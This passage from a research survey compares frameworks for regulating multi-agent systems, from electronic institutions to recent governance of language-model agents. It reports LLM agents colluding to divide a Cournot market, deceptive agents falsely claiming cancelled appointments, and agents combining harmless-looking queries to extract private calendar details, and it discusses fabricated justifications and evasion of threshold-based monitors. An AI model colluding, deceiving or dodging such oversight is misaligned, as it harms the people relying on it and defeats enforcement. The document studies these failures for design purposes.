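Bench-Capon and Modgil expect a justified violation to become an exception to the norm, so that agents need not work out the same problem again. This is how American courts developed the exception that allows police to search cars without a warrant. But in Slavkovik and colleagues' architecture, a norm exception leaves the rules unchanged, and only civil disobedience triggers a review. An auction house that has waived the fine for twenty agents that disabled infected files would be wise to review its rule even without civil disobedience.

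Davide Dell'Anna and others have automated norm revision using data on whether a norm helps the system achieve its objectives. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) call a revision a relaxation if fewer behaviours violate the new norms, and a strengthening if more do. In one example, no car should spend more than 35 minutes on a 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h. A car that obeys the limit takes at least 40 minutes, so obeying the norm defeats the objective. Raising the limit to 20 km/h reduces the minimum time to 30 minutes. Reducing the fine would also help, because more drivers would then speed.

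Two later systems use data collected while agents are running to choose revisions. The system in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) revises the fine, and the one in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) revises the rule.

| | Revising the fine (2019) | Revising the rule (2022) |
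|---|---|---|
| Inputs | records of compliance, circumstances and results; what agents would pay to violate | records of behaviour, each labelled good or bad for the system; the current rule |
| Decision step | estimate whether the objectives are more likely when agents obey or violate | generate candidate rules and choose those that best separate good from bad behaviour |
| Output | a new fine | a new prohibition |

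The 2019 system makes its estimate with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. Suppose items sell at fair prices in 80 per cent of auctions where agents obey the ban on withdrawing bids in the last hour, and in 60 per cent of those where they break it. The ban would seem to help, so raising the fine would make sense. If the figures were reversed, the auction house should consider lowering the fine.

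The agents' preferences show how high the fine needs to be. If 60 per cent of agents would pay up to €20 to withdraw late, 30 per cent up to €30 and the rest nothing, a fine of €10 leaves 90 per cent with a reason to violate. At €25 this falls to 30 per cent, and at €35 to zero. In a traffic simulation, the system found suitable fines faster than methods that did not use these preferences.

The 2022 system revises rules without information about what agents want. Suppose withdrawals are banned from 11:00, and somebody at the auction house labels withdrawals at 10:30 and 11:15 as harmless and one at 11:45 as harmful. The current rule wrongly forbids the 11:15 withdrawal, and a ban from 11:30 would classify all three correctly. Deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so the system uses a faster method to find a better rule, not necessarily a perfect one. In tests on a simulated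 highway, the revised rules were significantly more accurate than the originals.

Neither system considers why an agent broke the norm. Both treat an agent that withdrew at 11:15 to correct a typing error the same as one that withdrew out of spite, if the results were equally harmless. This makes it hard for agents to persuade the system to weaken a rule, but a protest about fairness also has no effect unless fairness is among the system's objectives.

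### Rationalised violations

An agent that can justify a violation can also invent a justification for one it wanted to commit anyway. Bench-Capon and Modgil's discussion of Aesop's fable shows how easily this could happen. The ant refuses to feed the grasshopper, which sang all summer and is now starving. This is unacceptable if the ant is putting its own pleasure above another's life, but the same refusal becomes easier to defend if the ant names justice as its value instead, on the grounds that the grasshopper knew winter was coming.

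An agent can easily justify a violation by citing an urgent deadline, which undermined compliance in the toner experiment. PAVE's prompt rules this out by specifying that time pressure never counts as necessity, and the threshold stops a large benefit from outweighing weak legitimacy. However, the same language model makes the decision and scores its legitimacy. Singh and Singh's three tests offer better protection here because other agents can use them to challenge the justification.

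In Slavkovik and colleagues' architecture, a violation counts as direct disobedience by default if the agent's claim fails validation. The minimum standard for validation only requires the argument to be relevant, consistent with the recorded account and not contradicted by reliable evidence. An agent that read a bid to make a profit could say it had seen malicious code that has since disappeared, and no evidence would contradict it. The auction house could require positive evidence, such as a copy of the code, but it would then punish some honest agents that had no time to make one.

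Requiring protesters to accept the sanction discourages false protest, but perhaps not enough. A group of retailers that would profit from a weaker ban on price-fixing might gladly pay a few fines to get the ban reviewed.

An agent can also create the emergency itself, for example by planting the malicious code and then opening the file to remove it. Such an agent could pass all three of PAVE's tests, because by then the danger is real. Alcaraz's test of responsibility, designed for agents that arrange their own exceptions, would be a useful addition to PAVE's tests.

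## Frameworks for regulating agent societies

Once an auction house has written its norms and chosen its sanctions, it needs software that applies them to agents it did not build. The frameworks for this differ in what they regulate (states, goals, actions or messages), whether they prevent violations or punish them, who enforces the norms, and whether the norms can change. Only some have working software.

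### Electronic institutions

An electronic institution regulates the messages that agents send. In *Communicating Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues say that it coordinates programs much as a conventional institution coordinates people. According to *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions* (2005), the specification of an electronic institution has four parts. The dialogical framework lists the roles and the messages agents can exchange. Scenes are the separate activities, each with its own order of messages. The performative structure connects the scenes and determines where an agent may go next. Normative rules attach consequences to actions, such as an obligation to pay after winning.

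A specification for the sealed-bid auction might have these scenes:

| Scene | Roles | Permitted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | bidder, registrar | apply, accept, refuse |
| Bidding | bidder, auctioneer | bid, withdraw |
| Opening | bidder, auctioneer | announce bids and winner |
| Settlement | winner, cashier | pay, confirm, release lot |

Designers draw the specification in a graphical editor called ISLANDER, and a program called AMELI runs it. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) emphasise that AMELI can interpret any such specification, so the auction house does not have to write its own control program. Each agent communicates through a governor, a small program that passes on only the messages the current scene allows.

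If a buying agent asks to see a rival's sealed bid, its governor discards the request, because the bidding scene contains no such message. The institution prevents this illegitimate action, so no sanction is needed. It can still let an auditor see the bid by adding an auditor role with its own message. The protection covers only messages that pass through the governors. If an agent breaks into the server and copies the file, it sends no message, so AMELI has no record of a violation.

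Price-fixing is harder to prevent. The designer can exclude all messages between bidders from the protocol, but two agents can still reach an agreement by email or through permitted messages. For example, an agent that bids €150.09 this week may be telling its rivals that it wants lot 9 next week, which they can read once the bids are opened. Bidders in American radio-spectrum auctions used the last digits of their bids this way in the 1990s. Every such bid follows the protocol, so the governors let it through.

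Accounts differ on whether agents can violate an electronic institution's norms. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* describes ISLANDER's norms as impossible to violate, but other researchers mention sanctions in ISLANDER's normative language or in AMELI. The accounts may differ because these institutions have two kinds of rule. An agent cannot send a message out of turn, but it can break an obligation to pay in a later scene by staying silent.

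The designer fixes the specification before the agents arrive, so it can be checked for mistakes in advance. *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2004) bases such a check on the dialogues that agents may hold. In the auction, the check could find, for example, that the winner has to pay but no path leads from the opening to the settlement scene. The disadvantage of fixing the specification is that changing a norm requires a new specification.

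### MOISE+ and JaCaMo

MOISE+ starts from an organisation's goals instead of its messages. Its structural part defines groups and roles, such as bidder, winner and auctioneer. The functional part breaks a large goal, such as selling a lot, into smaller ones and collects these into missions. The deontic part specifies which missions each role must or may take on.

JaCaMo is a programming platform that combines MOISE+ with a language for BDI agents and a way of programming the shared objects they use. It translates the organisation's specification into a normative language whose obligations attach to goals. The payment norm would work like this:

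1. An agent wins lot 7 and takes on the role of winner, which obliges it to commit to the mission of settling the sale.
2. Opening the bids makes the goal "lot 7 is paid for" ready to pursue, so the platform creates an obligation for this agent to achieve it within two days.
3. If the agent pays in time, the platform marks the obligation as fulfilled.
4. If the deadline passes first, the platform marks it as unfulfilled and informs the other agents, one of which may then apply a sanction.

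MOISE+ therefore suits cooperative work with deadlines, such as the bottling plant described earlier, whose sanctioning language extends JaCaMo's. The same language lets a designer make some violations impossible. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* lists S-MOISE+, an older implementation, among the systems whose norms agents cannot violate. Designers have also built MOISE+ systems whose agents change the organisation by revising their own roles and missions.

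MOISE+ is built on goals, but these are the goals an organisation gives to its members, so the framework is not well suited to dealing with illegal goals that agents bring with them. For example, leaving "have an agreement with the rivals" out of every mission does not stop price-fixing agents from pursuing that goal.

The auction house must therefore handle both violations by other means. The shared object that stores the bids can keep them hidden until the opening. If it allows early reading but reports it, a norm can oblige the auctioneer to fine the reader. A similar norm can cover price-fixing agreements, but only after an agent or person has reported one.

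| | Reading a sealed bid | Fixing prices |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic institution: express | yes, by omitting the message | only for agreements made through its own messages |
| Electronic institution: prevent | yes, if every request goes through a governor | only within the institution |
| Electronic institution: punish | not needed if prevented | only with evidence from outside |
| MOISE+ in JaCaMo: express | yes, as an extra norm outside the missions | yes, as an extra norm outside the missions |
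| MOISE+ in JaCaMo: prevent | yes, through the object that stores the bids | no |
| MOISE+ in JaCaMo: punish | yes, if the object reports it | only after a report |

### Separate norms for enforcing and legislating

López y López and colleagues use further norms to specify who may punish violations or change the rules, which neither of the previous two frameworks covers in much depth. Their framework divides authority among three roles: defenders punish violations, promoters reward compliance, and legislators issue and abolish norms.

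An enforcement norm must be activated by a violation of another norm, and its goals must include every punishment listed in that other norm. An example is the norm described earlier that obliges the cashier to collect the €50 fine for late payment. If the auction house raised the fine to €80 in the payment norm but did not change the cashier's instructions, the cashier's norm would no longer count as enforcing the payment norm. This requirement lets the winner and the cashier rely on the same figure.

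Reward norms work similarly but apply when an agent complies. Legislation norms permit certain agents to issue or abolish norms in certain circumstances. López y López and colleagues justify restricting these powers on the practical grounds that, if any agent could punish, an offender might be punished several times for one violation and selfish agents might demand unjust punishments. An agent also adopts a new norm only if a recognised authority issued it, so a buying agent can ignore a rule that a rival invents.

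Norms of this kind cover price-fixing directly, but they cover reading a bid only if the state records it. In either case, a defender must first learn of the violation, and the framework provides no way to detect it. López y López and colleagues wrote the framework in Z, a mathematical specification language, so an auction house could not run its sales on it. The fuller account, *Social Power and Norms* (Lopez y Lopez, 2003), includes a simulation testbed for societies of agents with different attitudes to norms, such as social and rebellious agents.

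### Artificial institutions

In *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, Fornara and Colombetti (2008) object that enforcement norms cover only the enforcer's actions. An offender may also have to act, for example by paying compensation, and somebody has to check that it does. They therefore distinguish active sanctions, which the offender must carry out, from passive sanctions, which authorise others to act against it.

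Like the payment norm described earlier, a norm refers to roles until an event activates it. The software then creates a commitment, an explicit record of what one agent owes another, for each agent in the role. For example, an active sanction for late payment could require an agent to pay the price plus €50 by Saturday noon.

| Event | State of the winner's commitment |
|---|---|
| Tuesday noon, the agent wins | pending |
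| Payment arrives before Thursday noon | fulfilled |
| Thursday noon passes without payment | violated |
| The agent pays the price plus €50 by Saturday noon | extinguished |
| Saturday noon passes without this payment | irrecoverable |

This fills the gap in the payment norm noted earlier, where the winner no longer had to pay for the drills after the deadline. The auction house, as the creditor, may also cancel the commitment.

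Authorising a sanction does not oblige anyone to apply it. To guarantee certain punishments, Fornara and Colombetti assign them to the system itself, treated as a special agent that can only follow its specification. In their example, an auctioneer in a Dutch auction, where the price falls until somebody accepts it, fails to lower the price in time. The system may then announce the lower price itself, so that the auction can continue, and reduce the auctioneer's reputation. The auctioneer also has to pay a fine.

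A commitment can concern a state or an action, so the framework can express both of the auction's main violations. But when checking prohibitions, it treats any unrecorded action as not having happened, so two agents that fix prices by email count as compliant. Agents can create commitments while the system runs, for instance by making a promise, but not norms. The 2008 paper specifies rules for software to follow, each with a triggering event, a condition and an action.

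### Norms for sociotechnical systems

Munindar Singh's approach also treats norms as relationships between parties, but it includes the people and organisations behind the programs. Each norm has a subject, an object, a condition, a content and an organisational context, which is the body that can hear a complaint. There are five types of norm. In the auction, a commitment requires the winner to pay, a prohibition forbids bidders to read sealed bids, an authorisation allows the auditor to read them, a power lets the auction house declare a winner, and a sanction specifies what happens to a bidder that breaks a norm.

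Noriega, Singh and colleagues explain how such a system combines the physical world, the computers, and the norms that give social meaning to events in both. As described earlier, the operator can prevent violations only in the part of the system its computers control, and the retailer is answerable for what its buying agent does.

In Singh's approach, either a central body or the participants can enforce norms, and further norms can regulate how participants introduce or repeal them. This flexibility suits an auction where retailers and sellers want a say in the rules, but it also leaves them much to decide, including who investigates a complaint. Singh's norms specify a system and do not come with one standard platform like JaCaMo.

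### Institutional AI and its governance graph

Researchers have more recently adapted these ideas to language-model agents. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) argues that an agent faces no consequences for breaking instructions in a prompt, so a capable agent may override them when they conflict with its objectives. The paper proposes that a separate institution impose consequences, and that it work the same way whatever kind of model an agent uses.

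The institution centres on a governance graph. Its nodes are an agent's possible standings, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and its edges are the permitted moves between them. A public file called the manifest contains the graph and the rules. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in public records, and another, the Controller, moves agents along the graph and applies the sanctions. The manifest stays fixed during a run, but designers can publish a new version.

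The simplest graph has two standings, active and suspended, and about three settings to choose. It treats a small infringement the same as a large one. A graph with four standings allows gradual escalation and ways back to good standing, but has at least eighteen settings.

Pierucci and colleagues claim that this approach scales well. Checking every pair of 20 agents for harmful interactions means examining 190 pairs, whereas designers can check a graph once and then track each agent's standing. This comparison understates the work the graph requires. Designers need to know how much agents gain from breaking a rule to be sure that a fine exceeds it, and a price-fixing ring of ten agents may gain far more than a ring of two. The Oracle also has to compare agents with one another to detect collusion.

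### The Cournot experiment

The companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tests the approach on a Cournot market in which firms may collude. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the total output determines the price. This market, taken from an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, has two firms selling two products. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2, where Q is the firms' combined output of that product. In the version considered here, one firm's costs are 40 a unit for the first product and 50 for the second, and the other firm's costs are the reverse.

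The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each sells only the product it makes cheaply. The table shows the value of this collusion, calculated with the standard formulas for such a market. Competition here means the Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by changing only its own output.

| Behaviour | Each firm's output, cheaper and dearer product | Price | Profit per firm per round |
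|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Market division | 60 and 0 | 70 | 1,800 |
| Equal cuts in output | 30 and 30 | 70 | 1,500 |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues score collusion in tiers from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The tier depends on how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with a competitive market. Complete market division falls in tier 4.

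The study compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no governance. In the second, their prompts contained a fixed written ban on collusion and market division. In the third, the Oracle used fixed thresholds, and no language model, to look for four signs of collusion: firms changing output together, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising. The Controller could issue a warning, then a fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could earn credits towards a lower fine by restoring competition, and each round they received a notice of their standing and how to improve it.

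By the deterrence calculation, the first level of fine should be enough if detection is fairly reliable. Market division earns a firm an extra 356 per round. The fine is 35 per cent of 1,800, or 630, so it outweighs the gain if the firm pays it at least 57 per cent of the time. At the highest level of fine, paying 20 per cent of the time is enough.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, first with the same model running both firms and then in each mixed pair. They ran each of these six combinations 15 times per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

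| Result | No governance | Written ban | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 (%) | 71.1 | 68.9 | 24.4 |
| Runs in tier 4 (%) | 50.0 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| Excess domination of a product | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Largest excess specialisation by a firm | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |

The institution reduced the average tier in all six combinations. The written ban had mixed effects. It reduced the tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok ran both firms, but with GPT-5 Mini the tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

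This is good evidence that the institution changed what the firms did, but the threat of punishment was not the only cause, as the agents also seem to have learned from being fined. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, or nearly five fines per run on average. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused 244 other requests for suspension because the suspected coordination had not lasted long enough.

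The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the fines. Agents under the institution received an updated notice every round, while agents given the written ban received the same text throughout. A version with the notices but no fines would show how much of the difference came from feedback alone.

Another weakness is that the Oracle checks for specialisation and domination, which also determine the tier, but firms can collude without either. In the last row of the table of profits, both firms restrict their output equally and earn more than under competition, yet their tier is 0. The Oracle might detect that their outputs had become too similar, but the main measure of success would not show the collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to get around fixed thresholds.

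The profit figures do not resolve this. Average total profit fell from 79,829 without governance to 66,815 with the institution, but fines accounted for part of the fall. The reported "profit excess" of 26.6 seems to compare profit from a whole run with the firms' joint profit of 2,889 from one round of competition. It therefore does not show whether the firms earned more than competing firms would have over the same number of rounds.

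In this report's terms, the institution punishes a forbidden state. Its rule requires firms to choose their outputs independently, but the Oracle detects only the outputs. A firm that aims to divide the market and one that specialises by mistake therefore get the same fine. The equal fines may be acceptable in a market where the harm is the same, but the results do not show whether any agent gave up an illegal goal.

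### The social harness and the Parsonian architecture

Institutional AI depends on a central body that can see the public record. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead propose giving each agent software that manages its dealings with other people's agents. Their experiments examined the problem this software is meant to solve, but they did not test the software itself.

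In the experiments, agents tried to schedule meetings for a professor and up to seven students or teaching assistants. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, though in some cases one ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each setting had ten runs. Even honest agents often failed. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4 and kept each conversation separate, they arranged a group meeting with seven assistants in only 20 per cent of runs. With mixed models the figure was zero, but it rose to 90 per cent when each agent could draw on all its conversations at once. A meeting between one professor and one student took an average of 162 messages with GPT-5.4, because the agents kept thanking and acknowledging each other.

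Dishonest agents did further damage by falsely claiming that an existing appointment had been cancelled. This worked in every run with GPT-5.4 and in 20 to 30 per cent of runs with the mixed models. In another test, several agents each asked about the professor's availability on a different day and combined the answers. No single request looked suspicious, and the professor's agent named the events on its calendar in every run.

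The proposed harness has five layers:

1. Verifiable identities show who sent each message and on whose behalf.
2. Reliable group communication determines who may speak next and delivers messages in order.
3. A personal firewall checks messages for deception, threats and claims the sender has no authority to make.
4. Shared norms specify how a task should proceed, such as how many people must agree before a meeting can go ahead.
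5. Institutions examine signed records afterwards and impose consequences.

The first two layers prevent some failures, the next two help agents detect others, and the last deals with whatever remains. In the auction, verifiable identities would stop an agent from bidding under another's name. The signed records would be less useful against price-fixing, because the offenders are the ones keeping them. An investigator would need one of the offenders to cooperate.

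The most ambitious and least tested proposal is *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026), which derives institutions for internet-wide agent societies from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Parsons held that a lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into four, giving sixteen institutions, including ones for legislation, enforcement and settling disputes.

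Ruan then divided each institution into four smaller functions and looked for all 64 in OpenClaw, a network of independently run agents. Ruan found at most 19 per cent of them, though the figure ranged from 17 to 30 per cent under different assumptions. OpenClaw had technical infrastructure but almost no active governance. The diagnosis relies on public documents, and the checklist comes from the same theory as the proposed remedy. A low score shows that OpenClaw lacks what Parsons' theory requires, but it doesn't show that adding the missing institutions would reduce fraud or collusion. Ruan calls the architecture a design specification, not a prediction that agents will comply.

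### Use outside research

There is little evidence of practical use. In 2013, Noriega and colleagues wrote that there were few actual applications of regulated multi-agent systems. Their examples include eBay, PayPal and Wikipedia, which have roles, rules and sanctions but did not need these frameworks to create them. Such platforms show that the general approach works, at least for people, but provide little evidence for ISLANDER or MOISE+. Other examples are simulations or research projects, such as a simulator for water policy. *Fencing the Open Fields* (Noriega, 2006) had already examined the practical side of building electronic institutions, so the shortage is not due to a lack of interest in applications.

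Language-model agents formed large networks before there were institutions to regulate them. Ruan reports that more than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for agents, though only about 12 per cent were active during one study. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no true agent society exists yet, because current systems do not combine individual objectives, governance, autonomy and large scale. On that view, nobody has tested any of these frameworks on the kind of society it is meant for.

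### Agents without fixed meanings

Formal institutions rely on every participant understanding messages and actions the same way. Noriega and colleagues list a shared, unambiguous vocabulary among their essential components. Language-model agents mostly exchange ordinary sentences, and Chugh and colleagues point out that even honest agents have to interpret them rather than follow an exact protocol.

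Part of this objection concerns the agent's beliefs and intentions. Older agent communication languages used these to define a message, which Chugh and colleagues consider untenable for language models because nobody can inspect a model's beliefs or intentions. Fornara and Colombetti's commitments avoid this problem. If an agent promises to pay €300, the commitment exists whatever the agent believes or intends, and the institution only has to check for the payment.

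Abstract norms are hard for software to check. *The role of Norms and Electronic Institutions* gives the example of a rule against discriminating by age between possible recipients of an organ. No procedure in the hospital's software contains an action called "discriminate" that a program could look for, so somebody has to specify which actions count. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* explicitly maps an institution's abstract terms to a particular setting, as when children playing football decide that two trees are the goalposts. The same norms can then apply in many settings, but somebody has to write each mapping and may overlook a form of discrimination.

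The Cournot experiment avoided the problem because its agents had to submit their outputs as numbers in a fixed format. Its success therefore does not show that an institution could govern agents that negotiate in ordinary language. An auction house can also require a fixed format for bids and payments, since a language-model agent can fill in a form. But it would need a person or another language model to interpret conversations that may contain a price-fixing agreement, and their interpretations would be subject to the errors described earlier.

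### Comparison of the frameworks

| Framework | What it regulates | Prevention or sanctions | Who enforces | Can norms change? | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic institutions | messages | mainly prevention | governors and other institutional programs | through a new specification | ISLANDER and AMELI |
| MOISE+ in JaCaMo | goals attached to roles | both | the platform detects, agents respond | yes, through reorganisation | JaCaMo |
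| Enforcement and legislation norms | goals, as states to reach or avoid | sanctions and rewards | defenders and promoters | yes, by legislators | formal specification and simulations |
| Artificial institutions | states and actions | sanctions | authorised agents and the system itself | not while running | specified rules |
| Norms for sociotechnical systems | states and actions | both, depending on what the operator controls | the parties and their organisation | yes, under further norms | no single standard platform |
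| Institutional AI | patterns in public records | mainly sanctions | Oracle and Controller | through a new manifest | experimental system, tested on Cournot markets |
| Social harness | messages | both | each agent's harness, then institutions | left open | proposal only |
| Parsonian architecture | whole societies, through sixteen institutions | both | specialised institutions | yes, through legislative institutions | proposal only |
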